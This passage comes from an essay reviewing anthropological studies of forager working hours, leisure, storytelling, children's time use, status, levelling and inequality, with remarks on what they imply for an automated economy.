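Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the averages across societies, and $\Sigma$ describes how much societies differ from them. When a society has little data, the model pulls its estimates toward the overall average instead of relying only on a few observations. This helps with the Yukpa of Venezuela, who contributed only 23 people.

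Men who did no commercial work worked an estimated 45.4 hours a week on average, and the average $\beta$ was 14.5, so the model predicts a week of about 53 hours for a man whose work is half commercial. These figures count learning as commercial work because people often learn things they need for trade. If learning counts as noncommercial, $\beta$ falls to 9.7 and becomes much less certain, although the model still gives a 91 percent probability that it is above zero. Women who did no commercial work worked about 53 hours a week, and commerce made no clear difference to their total.

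In a second analysis, Bhui and colleagues added time diaries from 14 industrial countries, compared whole societies, and found a similar result. Men's hours rose from about 46 a week to 56 or 57 as work went from entirely noncommercial to entirely commercial. Women's hours started at 54 and rose by less than three, an increase that could be due to chance.

These surveys covered people aged 15 to 64, whether or not they had jobs, and counted housework everywhere, so the comparison is of total work.

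The ten-hour rise probably overstates the difference between men in noncommercial societies and those in industrial countries. No country's work is entirely commercial, because people everywhere do unpaid housework and childcare. If two-thirds of men's work were commercial, the fitted line would put their week at about 53 hours, only seven more than in a society without commerce. The diaries also covered all 24 hours, whereas the spot checks stopped at night. One fieldworker guessed that people slept for at least 95 percent of the unobserved hours, so up to four hours of work a week could have gone unrecorded. Together, these corrections could reduce the gap to about three hours.

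Longer working hours do not necessarily mean more physical effort. Bhui and colleagues estimated the energy that each activity takes and found no clear evidence that people who did more commercial work used more energy. Men in subsistence economies may have used the most. Newer data from three villages in northern Laos are consistent with this. *Interindividual Variation in Chronic Inflammation in Northern Lao People's Democratic Republic* reports that villagers who were more involved in markets spent fewer hours on moderate or vigorous activity.

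Bhui and colleagues do not claim to know why men who work commercially work longer hours. Sahlins thought markets create new wants. Economists would add that an extra hour of work is worth more when it can buy something. Either explanation could apply to men whose wants had not changed until there were goods to buy, so the correlation cannot show whether foragers wanted little because they preferred to live that way or because they lacked alternatives.

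### Why farming costs leisure in one study and not in another

Dyble and colleagues found that the Agta lost leisure as they moved away from foraging, while Kraft and colleagues found no difference in work hours between foragers and horticulturalists. These results are less contradictory than they seem, because both are imprecise and consistent with an increase in work of a few hours a week. The studies also addressed different questions. Kraft and colleagues compared peoples living in different places, where a rich river or poor soil can easily hide the effect of farming. Dyble and colleagues held most of these local conditions constant, but they studied only one people.

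The two teams also counted different activities. In the Agta study, work outside camp includes collecting goods to sell but excludes preparing food at home. Kraft and colleagues focused only on subsistence and tried to include food processing. A family that switched from gathering wild roots to growing a crop that was quicker to prepare could spend more time outside camp but less time on food overall.

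The most important difference may be who owned the fields. Few Agta have their own rice fields. They plant, tend and harvest rice on other people's farms, which can yield up to three crops a year and need labor almost constantly. The horticulturalists in the other study mostly produced food for their own households and could stop when they had enough. The change Dyble and colleagues measured was therefore partly a move from foraging to farming and partly a move from working for oneself to working for others.

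*Oil palm and gendered time use* compares villagers in Indonesian Borneo who cultivated their own shifting plots with villagers who worked in the oil palm sector, largely for wages. Because both groups lived from agriculture, the comparison helps separate the effects of wage work from those of farming. Women in the oil palm areas worked about two hours a day more, had 72 minutes less for leisure and personal activities, and slept 45 minutes less. Men's leisure was about the same in both places. As among the Agta, it was women who lost leisure time when work moved to other people's land.

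This supports the idea that paid labor lengthens the working day more than farming does. Bhui and colleagues also found longer hours with commercial work, but among men. Childcare and housework cannot explain the discrepancy, because Agta women's leisure, the time left after all kinds of work, fell too. The discrepancy may depend on which jobs the local market offers women. So far, the evidence that commercial work tends to take up more time is better than the evidence about whether men or women work the extra hours.

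### How far living foragers represent past ones

Very few of the people in these studies lived only by foraging. Of the eight small-scale societies that Bhui and colleagues used, only the Efe of the Ituri Forest, in what was then Zaire, came close. The 43 Efe in the data worked less than all but one of the other groups. The other seven societies were mostly gardeners who also foraged, along with farmers and herders. The 45-hour week for men without commercial work is therefore mainly a finding about small-scale farmers, although the paper's title refers to Sahlins's affluent foragers.

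Foragers who still hunt and gather most of their food often depend on farmers for the rest. In four Agta camps with suitable records, people sold or traded 28 percent of their foraged food by weight, and half of their meat and fish. A kilogram of fish bought about a kilogram of rice, which has about three and a half times as many calories. Trading meat for rice gave them about two and a half times the calories. Without farmers nearby, the Agta would have had to spend longer finding starchy food in the forest, or eat less of it.

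Modern tools save time as well. Gross describes an experiment in New Guinea in which men cut down trees 4.4 times as efficiently with steel axes as with stone ones. In one South American village, hunters with shotguns got more than four times as much meat per hour as neighbors with bows. But people must work or trade to get these tools, and Gross notes that most studies of hunting efficiency leave this out.

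Other changes have made foraging harder. The habitats left to foragers may hold less game than they once did. Gross and his colleagues found that in Brazilian villages with longer contact with outsiders, people had less access to land and usually got less for an hour of subsistence work. Nobody knows whether such losses outweigh the time trade and metal tools save. The figures for living foragers could be too low or too high for the Stone Age, so none of them can be taken as the natural human working week.

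The Agta are also a poor model for the first farmers. Wet-rice farming probably produces much more than early agriculture did, and early farmers had no landowning neighbors to work for. Abigail Page, a researcher on the Agta study, warned in the university's announcement against extrapolating from living foragers to prehistoric societies.

These doubts count against Gray's argument, which depends on how humans lived while they were evolving. They matter much less to the modest claim that people can live with a third of their daylight free, because the Agta's leisure is real even though they trade with farmers.

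Spot checks usually miss evenings and nights, so records of those hours would help. Wearable sensors can provide some of them. *Patterns of physical activity in hunter-gatherer children compared with US and UK* (2025) describes a study in which BaYaka children wore wrist motion sensors that recorded their activity and when they slept. But a wrist sensor cannot distinguish digging for yams from dancing, so researchers would still need observers.

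The table converts the main estimates to hours a week. The same Agta adults work 25, 45 or 55 hours a week, depending only on how work is defined.

| People | What counts as work | Hours a week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agta adults in ten camps | Foraging, farm labor and other work outside camp | 25 (men 35, women 15) | Dyble and colleagues |
| The same Agta adults | Work outside camp and domestic chores | 45 (men 51, women 38) | Dyble and colleagues |
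| The same Agta adults | Work outside camp, chores and direct childcare | 55 (men 56, women 54) | Dyble and colleagues |
| 14 forager societies | Getting food and, where possible, processing it | 32 (range 18 to 49) | Kraft and colleagues |
| 22 horticultural societies | Getting food and, where possible, processing it | 29 (range 13 to 60) | Kraft and colleagues |
| Hadza adults | Getting and processing food, tool-making, eating, fetching water and firewood | Men 50, women 40 | Kraft and colleagues |
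| 22 small-scale and industrial societies, predicted for no commercial work | Food production and preparation, housework, making things, childcare and learning | Men 46, women 54 | Bhui and colleagues |
| The same 22 societies, predicted for entirely commercial work | Commercial activity, including shopping | Men 56–57, women 56–57 | Bhui and colleagues |

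## How foragers spent and valued their time

Counts of working hours leave out much of foragers' time. Agta adults had about a third of their daylight free, and the !Kung at Dobe did not go out for food on most days. Some fieldworkers recorded who sat near whom, what people talked about after dark, and which neighbors they most wanted to live with.

### Company in camp

Agta adults usually had company when they rested. Dyble and colleagues recorded who was within about ten meters of each person they saw in camp. In 71.9 percent of their 1,491 sightings of adults at leisure, at least one other adult was that close, and in those cases an average of 2.2 others were nearby. About half of these companions were neither blood relatives nor in-laws.

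Being within ten meters of another adult is weak evidence of friendship. The camps averaged 36 people and were small enough that a researcher standing in the middle could see what most of them were doing. Two people asleep in the same patch of shade would count as company. But the measure counts only adults as company, so adults in the remaining 28 percent of sightings may have been with children. The figures still make it unlikely that free time among the Agta meant hours of isolation, one of the things people fear about life without a job.

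### Talk by day and by firelight

The Agta observers stopped at dusk. Polly Wiessner's notes on the !Kung cover the evening as well. She took them in July, August and November 1974 at Dobe and at another settlement, /Kae/kae, and published a comparison of day and night talk forty years later. Peaceful Societies, a website of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, explains that she included only conversations among five or more adults that lasted at least 20 to 30 minutes. There were 174 of them. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reports that 122 took place by day, which leaves 52 at night. The night figures below for complaints and economic matters come from The Namibian's *When Bushmen sit around a fire, what do they talk about?*

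| Main subject | Daytime conversations | Nighttime conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism, complaint and conflict | 34% | 7% |
| Economic matters, such as plans for foraging | 31% | 4% |
| Stories | 6% | 81% |

Joking made up another 16 percent of the daytime conversations. Wiessner told the Los Angeles Times that daytime talk was "kind of nasty a lot of the time". People rebuked someone in more than two-thirds of their daytime conversations about social matters such as food sharing, kinship or gifts. At night they told stories about many of the same subjects. They might discuss a couple's quarrel in the afternoon, for example, and tell stories about past marriages that evening. The stories were mostly about people the listeners knew or knew of. Tellers avoided boasting and did not single out heroes, and listeners sometimes wept or rolled about laughing.

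The contrast is too large to be due to chance, even though 81 percent of 52 conversations is only about 42. But the percentages measure shares of conversations rather than hours, and the five-adult minimum excludes quiet talk between couples or neighbors. People who joined a large group at a fire may have come for the stories. Food was also short in 1974, which could have made the daytime talk more anxious and quarrelsome than usual.

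Many North American forager groups had rules about when to tell stories. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* finds that they commonly forbade storytelling by day or in summer and saved it for winter nights, probably because it would have taken time from getting food. Linguists who asked for stories in summer sometimes annoyed people, who had more active things to do. These rules suggest that getting food took priority over storytelling, but also that people were tempted to tell stories during working hours.

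### What a storyteller was worth

Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, roughly measured how much the Agta valued stories. They asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers, hunters, fishers, tuber gatherers and healers in their camp. In a separate interview, people named up to five others they would most like to live with.

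Skilled storytellers had nearly twice the odds of being chosen (odds ratio 1.95), after the researchers adjusted for kinship, age, how far apart people lived and their other reputations. The odds ratio was 1.5 for skilled fishers and lower for hunters and tuber gatherers. The margins of error for storytelling (about 1.6 to 2.4) and fishing (1.1 to 2.0) overlap, so the evidence that storytelling mattered is stronger than the evidence that it mattered more than fishing. The result is still striking because these people share food widely, so a good fisher would help everyone in camp eat better.

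Smith and colleagues think that stories help people cooperate by spreading common rules. In one of the four tales that Agta elders told them, the sun and the moon fight over who will light the sky, find that they are equally strong, and agree to divide the work into day and night. About 70 percent of 89 stories from seven forager societies dealt with social behavior. The researchers also gave 290 adults portions of rice to keep or give to named camp-mates. People kept 63 percent on average but gave more away in camps where a larger share of members were known for storytelling.

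That correlation could instead exist because people who get on well tell more stories. People may also have nominated their friends as good storytellers because they liked them. The researchers checked fishing reputations against actual catches in one camp, but for storytelling they had only their own impressions. Older people were more likely to be known as good storytellers, and Agta over 50 also had the most leisure, well over 40 percent of their daylight hours. Telling stories may have been one way for them to remain wanted once they did less of the heavy work.

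### Dancing, visiting and gambling

The !Kung also spent some evenings making music and dancing. Their most important ritual was the healing dance. Women sat around a fire, clapping and singing, while dancers, most of them men, circled them for hours. Some dancers went into a trance and laid their hands on everyone present to draw out sickness. Lee wrote that men who had a run of bad luck sometimes stopped hunting for a month or more and spent their time mainly on visiting, entertaining visitors and, above all, dancing.

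Sahlins, drawing on Woodburn, described Hadza men who spent most of the day gambling, for days on end, during the dry season. They sometimes lost the metal-tipped arrows they needed to hunt big game.

Ritual is harder to quantify than rest or foraging. Observers who made spot checks only in daylight would miss an all-night dance and record only the dancers' sleep the next day. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Hunting and gathering* lists playfulness in ritual among the traits that researchers have suggested many forager peoples share, so observers could also reasonably disagree about whether to count an evening as religion or entertainment.

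### How children became useful

Children moved gradually from play into work. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2022), in *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation*, combined 85,597 observations of 690 children and adolescents, aged about 3 to 18, in twelve societies that foraged for at least some of their food. Play took up between 9 and 58 percent of observations at ages 3 to 6, depending on the society, and declined after that. Time spent producing food rose from 11 percent at ages 7 to 12 to 21 percent in adolescence, and time spent on domestic work rose from 12 to 19 percent. Girls did more childcare than boys.

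Societies varied widely around the averages. Children aged 7 to 12 spent 1 percent of their time on food production in one society and 26 percent in another. Some of the variation had practical causes. Children did less childcare and housework where water was poor or scarce and where there were elephants, hippopotami and other dangerous animals, although they spent about the same share of their time on food production. Earlier research among the San, the wider group of peoples that includes the !Kung, found that a mother and child got more food per hour if the child stayed in camp and helped process food than if the child came along to gather.

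Forager children often practiced adult work through play. *Let's Play at Digging* (Mateos, Zorrilla-Revilla and Rodríguez, 2022) cites many reports of children acting out foraging and chores in their games. It also cites figures for the Mikea of Madagascar, whose children spent about 66 percent of their time on play and other leisure and 5 percent digging tubers. Adolescents spent about 10 percent of their time digging tubers. !Kung and Hadza children could gather between half and all of the energy they needed in a day, depending on their age, sex and what they were collecting.

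Lew-Levy and colleagues interpret this early work as on-the-job training that also helps the household immediately. Half of the societies had no school on site, and only the Mayangna children of Central America attended school regularly, so most children learned useful tasks by doing them. In a wage economy, many people study for well over a decade before anyone depends on what they produce. The forager pattern seems to give children an earlier sense of being needed, but the observations cover only what children did, so they can't show whether an eight-year-old sent to fetch water felt needed or imposed upon.

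The twelve societies also only loosely fit the strict definition of foragers. Non-foraged food made up 5 percent of the diet among the Hadza and 97 percent among the Matsigenka. About 70 percent of the children came from five societies that got more than three-quarters of their food from farming, herding or trade. The gradual move from play to work therefore describes small-scale societies in general, and the amount of work recorded is not a good estimate of how much forager children work.

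### Whether a hunt is work

Observers of children had to decide which activities were play. Lew-Levy and colleagues defined play as activity that children pursue for its own sake and for enjoyment, so observers had to guess at children's motives. In the data sets that allowed two labels for one moment, observers used two only 2.6 percent of the time. Either the activities were fairly distinct or the observers had become used to choosing one.

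Kaplan doubts that a boundary between work and leisure exists for adult foragers. In a wage economy, he argues, "work" usually means what people do for pay and "leisure" means everything else. Effort doesn't distinguish them, because skiing is harder than many jobs. Nor does the type of activity, since an anthropologist is working when reading a textbook but not when reading a novel. Without pay, the only remaining difference is that people have to work but choose their leisure.

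Hunting can feel like rest and duty at once. *The Best Part of Life* (Condon, Collings and Wenzel, 1995) reports interviews with young married Inuit men in Holman, in the Canadian Arctic. One called being out on the land "the best kind of R and R there is", and added that it gets cold sometimes "but you gotta do it". Another pitied an uncle who stayed at home and missed "the best part of life". These men could buy food at a store, so their accounts are better evidence of the pleasure of hunting than of how it feels when a family will go hungry if the hunter fails. Not all accounts of Inuit hunting are so enthusiastic. Arctic Focus' *Inuit Childhood and the Subsistence Hunt* (2026) profiles Noah Mosesee, an Inuk who has gone out on the land since his mother carried him on her back, and for whom hunting "carries no romance", in the journalist's words.

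Walking for a day to see relatives in another camp is just as hard to classify, because the visitors may have looked forward to the trip for weeks and also owed their relatives the visit. If obligation makes an activity work, Wiessner was right to count the upkeep of such ties as work, but a family lunch that someone today attends out of duty is work too.

Both cases become clearer if one asks separately whether people needed an activity and whether they liked it. A hunt can be both needed and liked. Cracking nuts for an hour a day was needed but perhaps not much liked, and people liked gambling away their arrows though they certainly did not need to. Despite Kaplan's objection, researchers can still count the hours people spent getting food if they say what the count includes. But the objection undermines the conclusions that all the remaining hours were free and that all the hours of work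 were a burden. Defenders of the thesis should admit that some of the remaining hours went to obligations such as visits, and critics who raise the forager week from 15 hours to 45 should admit that people enjoyed some of the work.

### What foragers called it

Foragers' own words would help settle how they saw these activities, but much of the evidence is secondhand. In *Why Hunter-Gatherers' Work Was Play*, Gray, drawing on other scholars, writes that by all accounts foragers had no concept of work as toil, and that some groups had no word for work in that sense or used one only for what neighbors such as farmers and miners did.

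Anthropologists who study work in general are more cautious. Folz and Smith (2024) point out in *Work/labour* that a local term translated as "work" may cover different activities from the English word, and that some peoples do not separate work from domestic life or ritual. *Sociétés avec et sans concept de travail* (Chamoux 1994) likewise describes some societies as having no concept of work, and others as dividing it among several categories or varying in what it includes. Translating a forager's day into English categories can therefore be misleading. But people can find a task wearisome without having a general word for such tasks, so these differences don't show that the day was pleasant.

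What foragers did is often more informative than what they said. The Hadza refused to farm because it was too much hard work, so they recognized toil and judged that farming involved more of it. That fits Gray's claim about neighbors. But Kaplan quotes Melvin Konner, who lived with the !Kung, on a woman who has eaten little but mongongo nuts for a week. She prefers to go hungry for a day rather than walk another ten miles to the groves in the heat with a child to carry. From her point of view, the trek is hard to describe as play. None of these studies collected ratings of gathering against hunting, or of either against an evening by the fire, so they don't measure how often foragers enjoyed their work.

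### Idleness, chosen and enforced

Konner's example also complicates the idea that foragers chose leisure. The woman in it chose to stay in camp, but only because the alternative was so unattractive. The !Kung who stopped foraging after the mongongo crop failed in 1974 had hardly any choice, because there was little else to turn to. Around /Xai/xai (also spelled /Kae/kae), heavy rain had scattered the game, and insects and cattle disease had made farm food scarce.

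Kaplan also cites Robert Murphy's memory of the Mundurucu, who hunted and gardened in the Brazilian Amazon. When torrential rain kept them from hunting, they had plenty of leisure but also gnawing hunger. The G/wi of the central Kalahari rested in the shade from about ten in the morning until four in the afternoon, because activity in the sun risked dehydration and heatstroke. In early summer they all lost weight and complained of hunger and thirst.

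Foragers chose leisure if they stopped working when another hour would have brought in plenty of food. Their idleness was at least partly enforced if more work would have brought in little or put them in danger. Body weight and complaints of hunger help distinguish the two cases. At Dobe in July 1964, nuts were still within reach and people's weights were fairly stable, so much of the rest that Lee recorded was probably chosen.

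When foragers chose to stop working depended on other people. Wiessner observed that !Kung men who had killed several large animals would stop hunting for a while and let others feed them in return. Women seldom gathered more than their families needed for a few days, partly because others would claim the surplus. Someone who stops for that reason may still want more food, which weakens Sahlins's inference that foragers worked short hours because they wanted little.

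Foragers who chose to rest had food and could usefully get more, while those kept idle by rain or crop failure had neither food nor a useful way to get it. In a fully automated economy, if the gains were shared, people would have food but could not usefully add to it. A forager camp came close to that only for a few days after a large kill, and everyone knew the meat would run out.

### Company, ritual and being needed

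Company is the best supported of the possible sources of meaning in these accounts. Adults rested near one another, and storytelling dominated the larger gatherings at night. The Agta wanted to live with good storytellers, so some of what foragers valued in each other had little direct connection with food.

The evidence that foragers valued productive activity is weaker. It relies on the remarks of hunters who had a store nearby and on children's slow entry into adult tasks. The Hadza's refusal to farm suggests that being productive was not enough, and that people cared a good deal about which kind of work they did. Descriptions of ritual are vivid but don't give the hours spent on it, and a healing dance was also a party and a treatment for the sick.

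Foragers' enjoyment of company is hard to separate from their need for food, because the same few dozen people supplied both. The neighbors who listened to a story at night had argued over the meat that afternoon, and a visit to distant kin was both a pleasure and a precaution against hunger. Company may have mattered so much because people's lives depended on it. We could learn whether it would have been enough on its own only by observing people who kept their camps, stories and dances after they no longer needed one another for food.

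## Status without wages

Hunter-gatherers had no promotions or pay to mark status, but they knew who was good at hunting, healing or telling stories, and they treated those people differently. In immediate-return societies such as the !Kung and the Hadza, a man could become well known for feeding his camp, but others would turn against him if he boasted or started giving orders.

### From the kill to the reputation

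!Kung hunters were expected to be modest about their kills. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969) reports how a man named /gaugo explained the custom. A returning hunter sits in silence until someone asks what he saw that day. He answers that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, "just a little tiny one", and the listener smiles, knowing that he has killed something big. In the morning, four or five people go out to fetch the meat. They complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones, and he has to agree and suggest leaving it for the hyenas. They then butcher the animal and carry it back for everyone to eat.

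Lee learned of the custom of insulting a hunter's meat when people insulted his own gift. To thank the people of /Xai/xai for a year's help, he bought a 1,200-pound ox for their Christmas feast, enough to give each of 150 guests four pounds of meat. Visitor after visitor told him that the animal was a wreck and that people would go home hungry. When the first cuts revealed two inches of fat, everyone except Lee rolled on the ground laughing. He later asked Tomazo, a fine hunter, why people insulted a man who was about to feed their children. Tomazo answered that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". He said the insults "cool his heart and make him gentle".

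The feast alone would be weak evidence of how the !Kung treated their own hunters. Lee kept a two-month stock of canned food among people who rarely had a day's supply, and he was the only source of tobacco for a thousand square miles, so they had particular reasons to humble him. But /gaugo and Tomazo described the same insults over ordinary kills, as did a Tswana man who had grown up and hunted with the !Kung. All three were describing a custom, and Lee did not count how often people followed it.

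The hunter also had limited control over the meat. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) notes that among the !Kung, the right to divide an animal could belong to whoever had lent the arrow that killed it. Dividing the meat was not always an enviable job. Lee saw owners of a kill spend up to two hours arranging and rearranging piles while recipients watched, and he recorded many arguments about unfair portions.

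Much forager food sharing was demand sharing, in which people hand over food because others ask for it, often loudly. Demand sharing can produce fairly equal portions even if hardly anyone wants equality for its own sake. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) asked 117 Hadza to decide in private how to divide food between themselves and another member of their camp. The most common choice overall was to take everything. When they started with more than the other person, 40.9 percent gave some away and 30 percent took even more. When they started with less, 58.8 percent took food from the other person, often more than they needed to make the portions equal, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026).

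The Hadza made these choices in private. In an ordinary camp, neighbors would have seen the larger pile and asked for some of it. The experiment therefore suggests that much of the Hadza's everyday generosity depends on other people being there to insist on it, but it does not show that they are stingy in daily life. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, also found that the Hadza had very different ideas about sharing cash or grain than about sharing meat, so the habit of sharing may not carry over to new kinds of wealth.

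Good hunters still became known. Listeners understood that a hunter who reported "a little tiny one" had made a large kill. The !Kung had a word, *//haiha*, for people who excelled at hunting, healing, gift exchange or dealing with others and whose success benefited the group. It can mean either "one who has things" or "leader". Ridicule and enforced sharing, together called levelling, stopped these people from turning their reputation into power.

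### Keeping reputation from becoming power

James Woodburn's paper *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) explains why power was hard to build in immediate-return societies. As Thomson and colleagues summarize it, nobody depended on a particular person for materials or training. People could also leave. *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers* (Smith, Hill and colleagues, 2010) reports that a Hadza camp of about 30 people moved roughly every six weeks, and that people went elsewhere when someone tried to boss them around. But Woodburn did not think these conditions produced equality automatically, because people had to keep asserting it.

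The anthropologist Christopher Boehm focused on how they did so. He assumed that people generally want status and will dominate others if they can. Among many other primates, a few strong individuals dominate the rest. Boehm argued in 1993 that foragers had reversed this hierarchy, with a united majority holding down anyone who tried to rise above it. They might first ridicule, ignore or disobey an overbearing leader. If he persisted, they could replace him, shun him or, in rare cases, drive him out.

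Boehm's argument suggests that status-seeking would not fade once people stop competing for jobs. If he is right, foragers still wanted status, and they lived as equals because they watched one another closely. They also had leaders. Garfield et al. (2020) note that anthropologists have documented leaders in every society they have observed. Among the !Kung, leaders gave advice and helped people reach agreement, but had no means of enforcing it, and the word for "chief" was a term of mockery.

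Thomson and colleagues checked how common these practices were by coding 543 paragraphs of ethnography on four African peoples: the Hadza, the San (who include the !Kung), the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the Okiek of East Africa. Moving away appeared in 48 percent of the Hadza paragraphs but only 5 percent of those on the Okiek, who inherit beehives and other property and are closer to a delayed-return society. Ridicule and other ways of enforcing norms appeared in 72 percent of the Mbuti paragraphs and 30 percent of the Okiek ones. These figures depend on what ethnographers chose to write about, and the Hadza and Okiek samples contain only 33 and 43 paragraphs.

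How the researchers chose these peoples matters more for the affluent-forager thesis. They first searched for descriptions of status in 73 forager cultures around the world. The first 400 paragraphs they read rarely mentioned egalitarianism and more often described some kind of hierarchy, though the search terms may have favored such passages. The team then turned to Africa because its foragers were among the most consistently egalitarian. Fierce levelling is therefore well documented for the peoples writers on automation usually cite, but it was not the rule among foragers everywhere.

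### Why men hunted large animals

The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes asked what a hunter gained from killing a large animal if everyone in camp had a claim to the meat. His family might get little more than neighbors who had not hunted. Hunting was also unreliable, and the men at Dobe killed nothing on at least three days out of four. Smaller game can bring steadier returns, and a Hadza man can sometimes hide honey and keep it for his household. Hawkes concluded that men pursue large game mostly for the recognition they get from feeding everyone, which is called the show-off hypothesis. The main competing hypothesis is that men hunt to provide for their wives and children.

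Some Hadza data support Hawkes. She and her colleagues found that children's growth depended on how much food their mothers brought in, not on how much their fathers did. *Status does not predict stress*, a study of Hadza women, cites evidence that the wives of men with good hunting reputations were no better nourished than other wives. Both findings suggest that a good hunter's family ate about as well as everyone else's, although the growth study had a small sample and covered only twelve months.

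Other Hadza data favor provisioning. Brian Wood and Frank Marlowe found that a hunter's household kept, on average, a larger portion of his catch than any other household received. Excluding stepfathers, men also brought in more food when they had more dependents. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) cites a study which found that men produced more of the less widely shared foods when they had a newborn in camp.

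The sharing data are easier to reconcile than the two theories. Suppose a camp has eight households and the hunter's gets twice as much meat as each of the others. His family then eats two-ninths of the animal and the neighbors eat the rest. Hawkes can cite the neighbors' seven-ninths as evidence, while her critics can cite the family's double share. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the man could have fed his family better by spending the same time on small game or honey. He may also have had other reasons to hunt, such as keeping neighbors willing to feed him when his luck was bad.

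The strongest case for recognition comes from the Meriam, who fish and hunt sea turtles on an island between Australia and New Guinea. Turtle hunters give their catch to several households or to feasts for the whole island, and receive nothing material in return. Yet they, and especially hunt leaders, have many more children than other men of the same age. Men known as good fishermen, political leaders or hard workers have no such advantage. Family background doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it also appears between brothers of about the same age when only one hunts turtles. But the qualities that make a man a good hunt leader might have attracted partners anyway.

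The dispute matters for automation. If men hunted mainly to feed their families, machines that supplied the food would remove the reason to hunt. If they hunted mainly for recognition, they were already putting a great deal of effort into something their families did not strictly need, and people might do the same when they no longer had to earn a living. But even on Hawkes's theory, hunters earned recognition by bringing home meat that other people wanted.

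### How equal foragers were

Smith and colleagues measured inequality in five populations that hunt, gather or fish. They counted as wealth anything about a person that helps to secure goods or services, including strength, skill and social ties as well as property. For each kind of wealth they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one household has everything. They also estimated how far wealth passed from parents to children. A transmission value of 0.25 means that if one set of parents has 1 percent more than another, their child will on average have 0.25 percent more. Lamalera, in the table below, is a whaling village in Indonesia.

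| Kind of wealth | People | Gini | Transmission to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Ache | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Grip strength | Hadza | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Hunting returns | Ache | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| All foraging returns | Hadza | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Gift-exchange partners | !Kung | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Food-sharing partners | Lamalera | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Housing quality | Lamalera | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Shares in whaling boats | Lamalera | 0.47 | 0.12 |

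For an overall figure, the researchers weighted the average for each class of wealth by how much they thought it mattered to people's wellbeing. Bodily wealth got a weight of 0.46, material wealth 0.15 and social wealth 0.39:

$$G = 0.46 \times 0.215 + 0.15 \times 0.357 + 0.39 \times 0.240 \approx 0.25$$

They compared the result with income inequality in Denmark, which also had a Gini of 0.25 and was among the world's most equal countries. The United States had a Gini of 0.41. On this basis they called forager inequality moderate and questioned whether foragers were highly egalitarian.

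The comparison with Denmark is shaky, because body weight and grip strength can't vary nearly as much as money can. The weights assigned to each kind of wealth are the fieldworkers' own judgments. Both measures of material wealth come from Lamalera, a settled village of about 1,200 people, so they are not evidence about property among the Hadza or the !Kung. The Ginis for hunting and foraging cover mobile foragers, but they measure what people brought in. Because people shared food widely, what they ate was probably more equal.

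The transmission figures are more informative about status. A value of 0.25 implies that a child of parents in the richest tenth is five times as likely to end up there as a child of parents in the poorest tenth. Social ties came close to that value, so some of the advantage of having well-connected parents lasted. Hunting skill did not come close, and each generation had to earn its reputation for hunting again. The sons of the best Ache hunters hunted no better than other men, although this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 49 father-son pairs. Ache boys learned from many different men, often without living with their fathers.

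Social ties were important among the !Kung, who had a system of delayed gift exchange called *hxaro*, in which a gift signaled a commitment to help in times of need. In the early 1970s, people had an average of 16 *hxaro* partners, with a range of 2 to 42, and spent more than three months a year living in partners' camps. People with more partners also had more possessions and more places to go. Someone with only two was therefore much more exposed to a bad season, even though !Kung society was one of the most egalitarian that anthropologists have described.

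Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, extend this criticism to all nominally egalitarian societies. They find inequality in seven areas, including leadership, gender, age, land and reproduction. They propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy, whatever their motives. Meliou and Ramoglou, in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, object that good circumstances do not give everyone the same opportunities. Among the Ache, for example, women took part in decisions but had less influence than men and were often quite subservient. Among the Hadza, only initiated men could eat certain prized cuts of meat.

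### Status and children

If levelling removed all the advantages of status, high-status men would have no more children than other men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested this by combining 288 statistical results from studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured status by physical size and strength, hunting ability, wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success by outcomes such as fertility, number of wives and surviving children.

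The overall association was 0.19, and among foragers alone it was 0.18, almost the same as among farmers. Among other male primates the association between rank and mating success was 0.80. These figures are on a transformed scale that stretches high correlations:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation. Converting back to $r$ leaves the human figure at about 0.19 and makes the primate figure 0.66. Squaring these shows that status accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in humans and 44 percent in other primates. The comparison is rough because the primate data cover only mating, while the human data also include outcomes such as child survival.

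So status brought foragers a small advantage. The confidence interval for foragers runs from 0.05 to 0.32, so their true advantage could be larger or smaller than farmers'. The advantage may be weaker where levelling is strongest. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that among the Batek of Malaysia, neither foraging success nor willingness to share predicted how many children people had. But *Polygyny without wealth* finds that among the BaYaka, who have little material wealth to compete over, men who were popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and that men with several wives had more children.

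The two Hadza stress studies come closer to measuring wellbeing than counts of children do, since having more children does not mean having a better life. According to their titles, status did not predict stress in men or in women. This would fit the idea that levelling makes low status easier to bear. But the researchers who studied the women say it is hard to choose a measure of status among the Hadza, and a poor measure could hide a real effect.

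### Foragers with nobles and slaves

Some foragers had hereditary ranks even though they worked without wages. On the Northwest Coast of North America, people who lived largely on wild foods such as salmon had nobles, slaves and stores of valuables. Smith and colleagues used a standard cross-cultural sample in which researchers had classed 26 of 38 forager societies as egalitarian, nine as having hereditary slavery and three as having social classes.

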